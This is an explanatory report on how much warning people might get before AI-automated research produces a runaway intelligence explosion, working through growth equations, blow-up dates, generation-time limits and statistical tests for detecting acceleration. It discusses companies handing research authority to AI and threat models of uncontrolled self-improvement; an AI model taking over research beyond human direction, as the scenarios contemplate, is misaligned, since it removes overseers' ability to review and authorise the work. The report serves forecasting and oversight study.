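# Warning time before a runaway in AI self-improvement: how early could acceleration be detected?

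## What is warning time, and what counts as detection and blow-up?

AI companies now use AI for much of the research that produces the next AI systems. If better systems speed up the research, and faster research yields still better systems, progress may keep accelerating. Researchers call the extreme version an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Warning time is how long passes from when an observer detects such an acceleration until it reaches some extreme. If it is very short, people would have to rely on preparations they had already made, because they would have no time to test systems, tighten oversight or slow the work down.

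### The feedback loop

The idea of runaway self-improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good implicitly assumed this step would repeat, with the first system building a second, the second a third, and each one better at AI research than the last. Even then, an explosion may not follow, because the gains can shrink. If one system improves its successor by 10 points, the next by 5, the next by 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

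People and AI systems now share the work of AI research, whereas Good's machine works alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure above 90% by November. Writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as a whole, up from under 1% in February 2026. At OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents were putting in 5.7 workdays for every human workday as of November.

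These are the companies' own figures, and they measure activity. An agent that runs for a day may contribute much less than a researcher does in a day, or occasionally more. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people still set the higher-level research directions and make the consequential decisions about training and release.

Whether the loop speeds up depends largely on whether research labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists summarise this in a returns ratio, r, which is the returns to research labour divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With AI doing all the research, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but these are uncertain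 enough that values below 1 remain plausible. Shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and months-long training runs could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far have not reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

### Kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80. Doubling time in this report means the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If the second series is yearly, its doubling time stays at one year. An exponential curve gets steeper on an ordinary chart even though its proportional growth rate is constant, so a steepening curve alone is not evidence of acceleration, which here means a rise in the proportional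 growth rate.

In super-exponential growth, the proportional growth rate keeps rising. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Starting from 100, it rises to 110, 132 and about 172. The doubling time falls from 7.3 months to 3.8 and then to 2.6.

Some super-exponential models reach infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and this report uses the term blow-up. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on computers, and each doubling of computer speed halves the time they need to achieve the next one. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third half a year. The infinite series adds up to four years, and the first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in speed, are complete about a day and a half before the end.

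Acceleration alone does not imply a blow-up. If the monthly growth rate keeps climbing by ten percentage points each month, as in Ord's series of 10%, 20% and 30%, the measure roughly follows the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The first doubling takes 3.7 months, the second 1.5 and the third 1.2, so an observer three doublings in would see shrinking doubling times, as in Solomonoff's case. But they shrink too slowly for their sum to stay finite, so the curve never becomes infinite at a finite date. The hundredth doubling comes after about three years and the ten-thousandth after about 31.

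There are physical reasons to expect something like this milder pattern. Ord shows that blow-up is impossible if each trip round the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, however large the improvement. A rising growth rate might also be a transition between two steady rates. Ord thinks it plausible that progress grows exponentially at first, at a rate set by human researchers, speeds up as AI takes over the work, settles into a much faster exponential and eventually flattens out near some ceiling.

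A blow-up date is therefore best read as the point before which the model must fail. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this kind to two millennia of world population and dated its blow-up to Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that world population was still finite. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond human level and "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time. For warning time to matter, only the explosion has to be physically possible. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would deliver a decade of progress every year.

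How fast progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. So a claim that AI progress is super-exponential means little unless the scale is specified. Blow-up is less sensitive to this choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

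### Choosing the date of the extreme

Warning time is the date of the blow-up minus the date of detection. An observer has to choose what counts as each event.

The extreme could be defined as the blow-up date of a fitted growth model or as a multiple of today's research speed. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed at the estimated levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

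A specific capability could serve as the marker instead. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) centres on systems that can do every task in AI research and development, which it calls ASARA. Pistillo and colleagues use a stricter marker, the point at which no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorises the research at a company. They say the companies expect to reach this point between 2027 and 2028. The stricter marker requires humans to hand over authority as well as AI to have the capability, so the two markers could be reached at quite different times.

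The choice of extreme can change the warning time a great deal. Li and colleagues rework the tenfold calculation as a series in which the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. Nine doublings, enough for roughly a tenfold rise in pace, take 17.3 months on average, and the complete infinite series takes 19.0. If an observer detects the acceleration in month 12, the warning time is 5.3 months for tenfold speed and 7.0 months for the blow-up. For full automation, which happens at month 0 in this calculation, it is minus 12 months.

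The blow-up date is the least robust of these markers. Li and colleagues show that it depends even on how "doubling time" is defined. In the smooth version of their model, the blow-up comes at 16.65 months if progress would double in 4.5 months at the current growth rate. If 4.5 months is instead how long the first doubling actually takes, with growth speeding up along the way, the blow-up comes at 19.00 months. A tenfold pace is easier to interpret and makes sense even if progress later levels off, though it still depends on which measure of progress the observer uses.

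### Choosing the date of detection

Progress is uneven even when its underlying rate is constant. A few good results may come close together by luck, and an observer can mistake them for the start of a runaway. A false alarm occurs when the observer announces acceleration but growth is steady. The false-alarm rate is the probability of making this mistake when growth is steady. A missed detection occurs when growth is accelerating but the observer concludes that it is steady. A detection date can be interpreted only alongside the rates of both errors.

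A stricter test for acceleration raises fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. In the model that Li and colleagues use, improvements arrive at random times. In this example, each improvement doubles capability, and acceleration cuts the average wait to 0.76 of the previous one, as above. One test is to announce acceleration if the second wait is shorter than the first. Under steady progress that happens half the time, so the false-alarm rate is 50%. Under real acceleration it happens about 57% of the time. A stricter test requires four waits in a row, each shorter than the last. Steady progress produces that pattern only once in 24 tries on average, which lowers the false-alarm rate to about 4%. But real acceleration produces it only about 9% of the time, so the test misses about 91% of real cases.

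Both rules ignore most of the information in the waiting times, so better rules exist. But under any rule, fewer false alarms mean more missed detections unless there is more data, and waiting for more data shortens the warning. Checking again after every new result makes false alarms more likely, because each check is another chance to mistake luck for acceleration. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate for one planned decision will therefore have a higher rate when a monitor repeats it for years.

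Warning time also depends on who is looking, so a government could have little even when a company has plenty. Much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies that are automating their research, and Pistillo and colleagues complain that these companies disclose it voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. An engineer with access to internal records might detect an acceleration months before a regulator who sees only released models.

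### Three ways the extreme could approach

In the simplest case, the growth rate visibly climbs. Doubling times might shrink from eight months to six and then to four and a half. An observer tracking the runaway quantity needs enough data to separate a real change from noise, but doesn't need a theory of the underlying mechanism. Because the warning comes from the runaway itself, some of the available time has already passed by the time the climb is clear.

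A stable state may also lose its resilience while its average level barely moves. A ball resting in a bowl that slowly flattens stays where it is, but it takes longer to settle after each small push, and eventually a push sends it out. Scientists who study tipping points call this slower recovery critical slowing down. For AI, the analogous sign would be temporary bursts of progress, perhaps after new training techniques, taking longer and longer to fade while the long-run trend still looks normal. This warning could in principle come before any acceleration, but it requires a steady state that progress returns to after a disturbance, and it's not obvious that AI research has one.

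The remaining possibility is a threshold jump, in which growth changes regime once some condition holds, after little or no change in the measured trend. Forethought describes the view that ASARA would be such a threshold because once AI can do all of the research, people no longer hold back the feedback loop. This doesn't require a leap in capabilities, since Forethought's analysis assumes only that ordinary software improvements feed back into the research. Economic history offers a loose precedent. In figures from the economist Robin Hanson that Hutter quotes, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years in the industrial era. These figures are too coarse to show whether the old rate had begun to rise before each change. If it had not, someone watching only growth would have had no warning time, however good their statistics.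 They would have had to watch the condition itself, which in AI research might be the share of the work that still has to wait for a person.

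## How much time is left when doubling times begin to shrink?

Suppose that progress speeds up smoothly and an observer can measure its growth rate exactly at every moment. The data then contain no random noise that could be mistaken for acceleration, so warning time depends only on how much the growth rate must rise before someone reacts. This is the most favourable case for a warning that comes from the runaway itself.

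### The growth law

Chan and colleagues take their model of the feedback loop from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ is the returns to research labour and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, Chan and colleagues assume that labour rises in proportion to software quality, because the same computers can run more AI researchers or better ones. Replacing E with a multiple of A leaves a single power of A:

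dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β

The constant c sets the starting pace, and the growth exponent ε sets how strongly the growth rate responds to capability. The exponent is positive exactly when the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is greater than 1.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, g = cA^ε. If ε is zero, g is constant and growth is exponential. Chan and colleagues average the estimates for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.

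The blow-up date follows in two steps. Since A grows at the rate g, A^ε grows at the rate εg, and so does g itself. In symbols, dg/dt = εg². This means that the reciprocal, 1/g, falls by ε in every unit of time. It therefore follows a straight line down and reaches zero after

time to blow-up = 1/(εg)

at which point g is infinite. The doubling time is 0.693/g, so it also falls in a straight line to zero.

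Chan and colleagues use an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software improvements make training more efficient. That puts g at 0.154 per month, and Li and colleagues calculate that blow-up comes after 16.65 months. Until then, the doubling time shrinks by 0.27 months, or about eight days, every month. On an ordinary chart, A would look almost flat and then nearly vertical, but a chart of the doubling time would slope down evenly from the first day.

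The returns ratio, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Ord, describing the same equation, puts λ at 1 or below because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's effort. That is hard to reconcile with an average λ of 1.40. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, ε drops to 0.28 and the calculated time to blow-up increases from 16.65 months to 23.3.

### What remains once growth has visibly risen

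The 1/(εg) rule holds at every moment because, under this law, growth depends only on A's present level, not on how A reached it. If the growth rate is now R times its initial value, the time left is 1/R of the original total. An observer who waits for the growth rate to double before reacting has therefore used up half the time, whether the total was six months or five years.

The table shows the time left for three growth exponents, all with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. With β at 1.01, an ε of 0.1 corresponds to an r of about 1.1, and an ε of 1.1 to an r of about 2.1, the top of the 90% credible interval for one of the three subfields. Apart from the 16.65 months, the figures are calculated from the formula and are not published estimates.

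| Growth exponent ε | Months to blow-up from the start | Months left at 1.5 times initial growth | At 2 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.39 | 16.65 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.1 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

If the endpoint is a tenfold growth rate rather than the blow-up, the total time is a tenth shorter. Going from double the initial growth rate to ten times that initial rate takes 26 months at an ε of 0.1, 6.7 months at 0.39 and 2.4 months at 1.1.

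How much AI has improved by the time of the alarm also depends heavily on ε. When the growth rate has risen by half, software quality A is about 58 times its starting level if ε is 0.1, but only 2.8 times if ε is 0.39 and 1.4 times if ε is 1.1. A slow explosion would therefore transform AI long before its growth rate looked unusual. In the fastest case, the alarm would come before software quality had doubled, so the observer would have very little progress to measure.

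### The seventeen-month estimate

Chan and colleagues get their estimate of about a year and a half by adding up the doubling times one by one, each about 76% as long as the one before, instead of using the smooth formula. For growth to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, times, which they round up to nine. The nine doublings take roughly 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months, or about seventeen months in total. The first three take 10.6 months and bring growth to 2.25 times its initial rate. The other six take less than seven months.

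Chan and colleagues' seventeen months is later than the 16.65-month blow-up in the smooth calculation because of the ambiguity in "doubling time" noted earlier. The first doubling takes only 3.94 months in the smooth calculation, but Chan and colleagues fix it at 4.5 months. That puts tenfold growth at about 17.1 months and the blow-up at 19.00. Their seventeen months is therefore the time to reach an extreme but finite level, roughly two months before the blow-up.

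The forecast counts time from full automation, not from today. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions are shaky, starting with the value of r. The estimates of r come from a period when researchers' computing power was also growing rapidly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Economists have tested equations of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, whereas a doubling every 4.5 months is more than a sixfold increase in a year.

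Computing power could matter most. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion isn't possible if research experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Nobody yet knows whether they do. Small experiments might reveal little about what works at the largest scale, which would require larger ones, or researchers might get better at extrapolating from small ones.

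### Different starting points and ceilings

The seventeen-month figure assumes that software progress starts at today's pace. But handing all of the research to AI could raise the pace before the feedback loop has any effect. If it made progress four times faster, the doubling time would be 1.1 months on the first day, and with ε at 0.39 the blow-up would be only 4.2 months away. Progress would reach ten times today's pace after about two and a half months. Most of the warning would then have to come before full automation, while AI was taking over the work piece by piece.

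*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gets a longer duration from a broader model. In this model, advances in one research sector make research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth blow up within six years.

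Six years is about four times the 19 months corresponding to the sum by Chan and colleagues. Differences in calibration probably explain more of the gap than the extra sectors do. The extra sectors are unlikely to be the reason, since the technological and economic loops in the model by Davidson and colleagues reinforce each other. The one-equation growth law, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, would take six years to blow up if ε were about 0.09. That is close to the slow case in the table, where an observer who reacts when the growth rate has doubled still has more than two years before it reaches ten times its initial value. But a model with several sectors has several growth rates, so the rule that half the time remains when the growth rate has doubled may not apply.

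Ceilings also lengthen the timetable. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. Suppose ε starts at 0.39 and declines by the same amount with every doubling of A, reaching zero after seventeen doublings. Growth would then peak at about ten times its initial rate. Calculated numerically, growth doubles after 9.0 months, only slightly later than the 8.3 months without a ceiling, but it reaches ten times its initial rate after 21.4 months instead of 15.0. An observer who reacted to the doubling would have about 12 months before growth became tenfold, nearly twice as long as the constant exponent suggests. With a lower ceiling, growth would never become tenfold, and an alarm predicting that it would would be wrong even though the acceleration was real.

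### Generation time

Ord objects to the equation itself because its solution compounds continuously, as if every small improvement immediately helped to produce the next one. In practice, an AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can improve its successor. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

Generation time and doubling time can behave differently. A loop that takes one month and doubles A has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples A. Doubling times can therefore shrink either because each trip round the loop gets shorter or because each trip brings a bigger improvement.

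Self-improvement can blow up, growing beyond any finite amount by a finite date, only if successive generations take less time. Ord proves this by noting that if every generation takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. A blow-up requires both that generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite total, and that the gains add up to more than any finite amount.

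A small difference in how quickly the trips shorten can decide between the two outcomes. If the nth trip takes 1/n of a year, the total time grows without limit, so there is no blow-up even if A is multiplied by 2^A on every trip. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and a gain of 1/n on the nth trip is enough for a blow-up, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

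Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving a model's initial training takes months. AI can redesign its own scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through tasks, in seconds. But scaffolding is only a small part of the system, so Ord expects repeated redesigns to run out of improvements unless the model changes too. If generation time stops shrinking while each generation still improves A by the same percentage, growth becomes the faster exponential that Ord considers plausible.

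In practice, it matters whether doubling times reach their floor before or after growth becomes extreme. At ten times the initial pace, A doubles every 0.45 months, or about two weeks. If each generation doubled A, the full loop would have to take two weeks. Chan and colleagues put current training runs at three months or more. With a three-month generation, a tenfold pace would require each system to be about 100 times better than the last, compared with about 1.6 times at the initial pace. Gains that large aren't impossible in principle, but predicting them is a much stronger claim than predicting that doubling times will keep shrinking.

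Developers could shorten training by making it more efficient, but this would use up some of their gains. In the growth law with ε at 0.39, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of A. If developers had to use one further doubling each time to halve training time, the pace would double only after 3.6 doublings, and the blow-up would move from 16.65 months to 23.1. Repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch might avoid some of this loss. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

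### What a finite record can show

A floor on generation time might become visible only late in an explosion. Until then, growth that is heading for a blow-up can look almost the same as growth that isn't. Ord argues that no finite set of measurements can confirm or rule out a blow-up without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. The outcome depends on how growth responds to capability at every level, including levels that no system has yet reached. High returns so far are evidence for an explosion, but Ord considers that evidence limited.

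The next table shows how much this matters for warning time. In all three cases, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and falls to 3.0 after about five and a half months. The first case follows the growth law with ε = 0.39. In the second, the growth rate rises by a constant percentage each month, as in one of Ord's examples of super-exponential growth without a blow-up. In the third, the growth rate rises by a constant amount each month, as in his series of 10%, 20% and 30%. The figures are calculated from these three rules.

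| How the growth rate rises | Doubling time at 2.8 months | At 5.5 months | At 11.1 months | Time from month 5.5 until growth is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth law, ε = 0.39 | 3.75 months | 3.0 months | 1.5 months | 9.4 months |
| Constant percentage each month | 3.67 months | 3.0 months | 2.0 months | 26 months |
| Constant amount each month | 3.60 months | 3.0 months | 2.25 months | 94 months |

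Halfway through the record, the doubling times in the first two cases differ by little more than two days, which is far too small a difference for real measurements of AI progress to detect. Yet tenfold growth is nine months away in one of these cases and more than two years away in the other. In the third case, it is almost eight years away. An observer at this point could be right that growth is accelerating and still have very little idea how much time is left.

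The curves are much easier to tell apart by month 11, when the doubling times are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.25 months. But if the growth law turns out to be the right description, waiting until then uses up more than half of the remaining time and leaves less than four months before growth is tenfold.

### A fixed deployment delay

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Ord's from a different equation. They assume that a new improvement takes a fixed time D to reach the AI systems doing the research. The research labour available today then depends on the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's frontier. They prove that any fixed delay above zero removes the blow-up in this model, however large r is.

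The proof divides time into steps of length D, the delay. All the labour in the first step comes from software that existed before the step began, so the labour is finite and produces a finite amount of progress. The same argument applies to every later step, so A never becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth is still very fast. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r every D months. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. The doubling times of A therefore shrink towards zero without A ever becoming infinite, which is the pattern Ord warns about.

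For warning time, the delay's effect on when growth reaches a high but finite rate matters more than the absence of a blow-up. Li and colleagues don't calculate this effect, but their equation can be solved numerically. With a three-month delay, the same λ and β as before, and steady growth with a 4.5-month doubling time up to the start, growth reaches 1.5 times its initial rate after about 9 months, instead of 5.5 without a delay. It reaches twice the initial rate after about 14.5 months instead of 8.3, and ten times after about 36 months instead of 15. An observer who reacts when the growth rate has doubled therefore has around 22 months before it reaches ten times its initial value, compared with 6.7 months without the delay. The three-month delay adds far more than three months because it slows every cycle of the feedback loop.

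How reassuring this is depends on whether real delays behave like the one in the equation. Li and colleagues caution that their proof doesn't cover systems that also have instantaneous feedback. Some improvements, such as better scaffolding, can reach working AI systems almost at once, and if these were enough to sustain self-improvement on their own, the delay from training runs would offer less protection. That delay could also shrink as AI makes training faster. In Ord's delayed equation, a blow-up becomes possible again if the delay falls towards zero quickly enough.

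Companies can measure delays now, unlike the future shape of a growth curve. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times, especially for the initial training of models and for later training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. If those times were falling along with doubling times, the short warnings implied by the smooth growth law would become more plausible. If generation times stayed at several months while doubling times shrank, each new system would have to bring a larger jump than the last for the acceleration to continue.

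## How many observations does it take to tell acceleration from a steady trend?

The calculations so far assume the observer can read the growth rate exactly. Real progress is uneven, so an observer needs enough results for a change in the trend to stand out, and collecting them takes time. In their October 2026 preprint, Li and colleagues calculate the fewest results needed under the conditions most favourable to the observer.

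### An ideal observer

In Li and colleagues' model, AI capability improves in separate steps called ideas. Each idea multiplies capability by 1 + h, where h is the idea size, so an h of 0.01 is a gain of 1% and an h of 1 is a doubling. The wait for the next idea is random, and having already waited a month does not change how much longer an observer should expect to wait. Waits of this kind vary widely. Their standard deviation equals their average, and about one in twenty lasts at least three times the average.

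Under steady growth, the average wait between ideas stays the same. Under acceleration, each idea multiplies the arrival rate by (1 + h)^ε, where ε is the growth exponent. With ε at 0.39, if each idea produces a doubling, each wait is on average 0.76 times as long as the one before, which is the factor used earlier. If each idea produces a 1% improvement, each wait is on average only 0.4% shorter than the one before.

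The observer sees every idea and when it arrives. They know the baseline rate, exactly how fast the waits between ideas would shrink under acceleration, and that any acceleration began with the first wait. After n ideas, they decide once whether growth is steady or accelerating. Li and colleagues look for the smallest n, written n*, at which the false-alarm and missed-detection rates are both at or below a chosen level, such as 5%.

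No real observer is in this position, as an example from the paper shows. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. An observer counting ideas could defend a count of 722, 719 or 372, and none of these counts measures how many of the results speed up AI research.

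### Why evidence grows with the cube of the number of ideas

Let ℓ = ε ln(1 + h) be the amount by which the natural logarithm of the arrival rate rises with each idea. After k ideas, an accelerating process runs e^(kℓ) times as fast as the baseline, or about 1 + kℓ times as fast when kℓ is small.

The best test adds up a score for each wait. Short waits raise the total and long waits lower it, and later waits count for more because the two hypotheses' predictions differ more for them. The wait after k ideas has a weight of about kℓ, and acceleration shortens that wait by a fraction of about kℓ. Multiplying the two gives the difference between the wait's average scores under the two hypotheses, which is about (kℓ)².

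Adding these gaps over n waits gives a total of about

S = ℓ² × (1² + 2² + … + (n−1)²) ≈ ℓ²n³/3

The hypotheses' predictions differ most for the later waits, and the evidence from each wait grows roughly as the square of its position in the record. The total evidence therefore grows roughly as the cube of the number of ideas, so twice as many ideas give about eight times as much evidence. If the arrival rate had instead jumped once to a new constant level, twice as many ideas would have given only twice as much evidence.

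The total score also fluctuates by chance, with a standard deviation of about √S. The two average scores are therefore √S standard deviations apart. If the observer sets the threshold halfway between them, either error requires a fluctuation of √S/2 standard deviations. For an error rate of 5%, that distance has to be z = 1.645. Setting √S/2 equal to z and solving for n gives the law that Li and colleagues prove:

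n* ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

With both error rates at 5%, the constant is about 3.19. The law becomes exact in the limit of small ℓ, and no other test on the same record of waits can do better. Lowering both error rates to 1% takes only about 26% more ideas. So when ideas are small, the stricter test shortens the warning very little.

### How much warning is left

The table gives exact results for a 5% error rate, with ε at 0.39 and the same initial growth rate as before (a doubling time of 4.5 months). The first waits follow from that growth rate, and the other figures come from Li and colleagues.

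| Idea size h | Average first wait | Ideas needed | Average time of the decision | Average time left to blow-up | Range of time left (5% to 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.36–10.82 months |
| 10% | 19 days | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.40–6.88 months |
| 100% | 4.5 months | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.85–2.80 months |
| 900% | 15 months | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.08–0.64 months |

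The short formula gives 129, 29, 7.6 and 3.4 ideas for these four cases, so it is accurate for small ideas and too optimistic for large ones.

When each idea improves capability more, an observer needs fewer ideas to detect acceleration, but more months. Between the 1% row and the 100% row, ℓ increases about seventyfold, which makes each idea far more informative, yet the number needed falls only from 130 to 9. The 130 small ideas together multiply capability by about 3.6 and growth by 1.7, while the nine doublings multiply capability by 512 and growth by about 11.

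By the time the observer can tell acceleration from a steady trend, the logarithm of the growth rate has generally risen by ℓn*, which is roughly 3.19 × ℓ^(1/3) and so increases with the size of each idea. The share of the expected time to the runaway that still remains is e^(−ℓn*). This share is 60% if each idea raises the growth rate by 1%, 9% if each idea doubles it, and 1% if each idea multiplies it by ten.

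The nine doublings in the third row are also the number that Chan and colleagues needed for their seventeen-month path to a tenfold pace. An observer of doubling-sized ideas would therefore reach 5% certainty at about the time progress was already ten times faster. If a tenfold pace is the extreme, this observer has no warning time. The average warning before a tenfold pace is 3.9 months with 10% ideas and 8.4 months with 1% ideas.

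Li and colleagues leave h as a free parameter without a direct empirical counterpart, so it is unclear which row is closest to AI research. Outsiders see only occasional model releases, while people inside a company see hundreds of small gains, but infrequent reporting does not by itself put outsiders in the third row. About seventy gains of 1% make up one doubling. Their random delays mostly average out, so the time for the whole doubling varies by only around 12%, whereas the time for a single doubling-sized idea varies by 100%. A rough calculation suggests that two or three doublings made up of small gains would be enough to reveal the acceleration, even to someone who never saw the individual gains. There would be no warning if progress itself depended on a few rare breakthroughs whose timing was a matter of luck.

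### Unknown baseline and unknown strength

The ideal observer knows two things that are hard to find out, and the first is the baseline rate. Without it, an observer can't compare a wait with the old average and can only test whether the waits shrink over the course of the record. Early waits then have to serve as the baseline, which removes three quarters of the evidence. Since evidence grows with the cube of n, making up for this loss takes 4^(1/3), or about 1.59, times as many ideas.

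Li and colleagues conjecture a value of 1.59 but have not proved it. If it is right, the number of 1% ideas would rise from 130 to about 206, and the average time left would fall from 10.1 months to about 7.5. The number of doublings would rise from nine to about 14, leaving roughly two weeks.

Detection is harder when the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be, only that ℓ would be greater than zero. Li and colleagues show that for any fixed number of ideas, some accelerations are so weak that their records are practically indistinguishable from those of steady growth. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss the weakest cases about 95% of the time. No single test can reliably catch every acceleration, so the designer has to choose the weakest one worth detecting.

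A weaker acceleration takes longer to detect, but it also takes longer to reach the blow-up, so the delay matters less for warning time. With 1% ideas and an ε of 0.1, detection would take about 320 ideas and nearly 18 months, almost three times as long as with an ε of 0.39, but the blow-up would still be almost four years away. These figures come from the cube-root formula and assume the observer was testing for an acceleration of exactly that strength. A test tuned to a fast explosion could take longer to detect a slow one.

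### Looking more than once

The theorem applies when the observer chooses in advance how many ideas to observe and then decides once. A real monitor would check again whenever new data came in.

Testing repeatedly as data accumulate can produce many false alarms. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates a school trial in which the treatment has no effect. A researcher applies the ordinary 5% test 100 times as each group grows from 10 to 1,000 pupils, and wrongly announces an effect in 37.6% of trials. The error rate can rise further with more looks at the data. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates 1,479 looks at a survey that grows to 100 million respondents, and the conventional tests raise a false alarm more than 90% of the time.

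Anytime-valid tests solve this problem. They keep a running score that, when there is no real effect, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often anyone checks it. In the school simulation, three versions of such a test had false-positive rates of about 2%. In the survey simulation, the rate stayed below 5% through all 1,479 checks.

This protection against false alarms delays detection. With a real effect and 200 pupils per group, the anytime-valid tests had detected the effect in 17% to 21% of the simulated school trials, compared with 52% for an ordinary test planned for that size. By 1,000 pupils, they had detected it in 89% to 95%. In an explosion, such a delay would reduce the warning time an observer was trying to gain. An observer who will check the data only a few times, on dates set in advance, can shorten the delay with a group-sequential test, which spreads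 the permitted risk of a false alarm over the planned checks.

### Unknown starting date

The ideal observer also knows when any acceleration began. Someone monitoring AI progress for years has to allow for a start at any time, and data from before the change can hide the signal of acceleration. Quickest-detection theory studies how to minimize the delay between a change and the alarm for a given frequency of false alarms.

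Its best-known tool is the CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Each new observation gets a score, the logarithm of how much more probable that observation is after the change than before it. The chart adds up the scores but resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative:

new total = max(0, old total + new score)

Before the change, scores are negative on average, so the total keeps being reset to zero. After the change, they are positive on average, so the total climbs, and the monitor raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold b. The resets prevent years of uneventful data from building up a large negative total, which would delay the alarm after a real change.

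*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which readings scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and after 500 readings their average shifts to 0.1. The shift is invisible to the eye, but a CUSUM chart with a threshold of 2 detects it 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift sooner, but it would already have raised a false alarm at reading 112.

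That run was lucky. With a threshold of 2, a standard approximation for CUSUM charts gives an average delay of about 250 readings if the total is zero when the shift happens, and an average of about 1,040 readings before a false alarm. Halving the threshold cuts the delay to about 90 readings, but false alarms then come about every 190 readings. With monthly readings, even the faster chart would take more than seven years on average to detect the shift.

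The choice of threshold depends on what the monitor wants to guarantee. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) points out that if the starting date is unknown and nobody assigns probabilities to it, the probability of a false alarm isn't well defined, so the theory uses the average time to a false alarm. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed setting a minimum for that average and then minimising the expected delay for the least favourable starting date and the least favourable data before it. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, this was the first theory of its kind. Lorden showed that Page's chart is optimal by this standard in the limit of very rare false alarms, and Moustakides later showed that it is exactly optimal.

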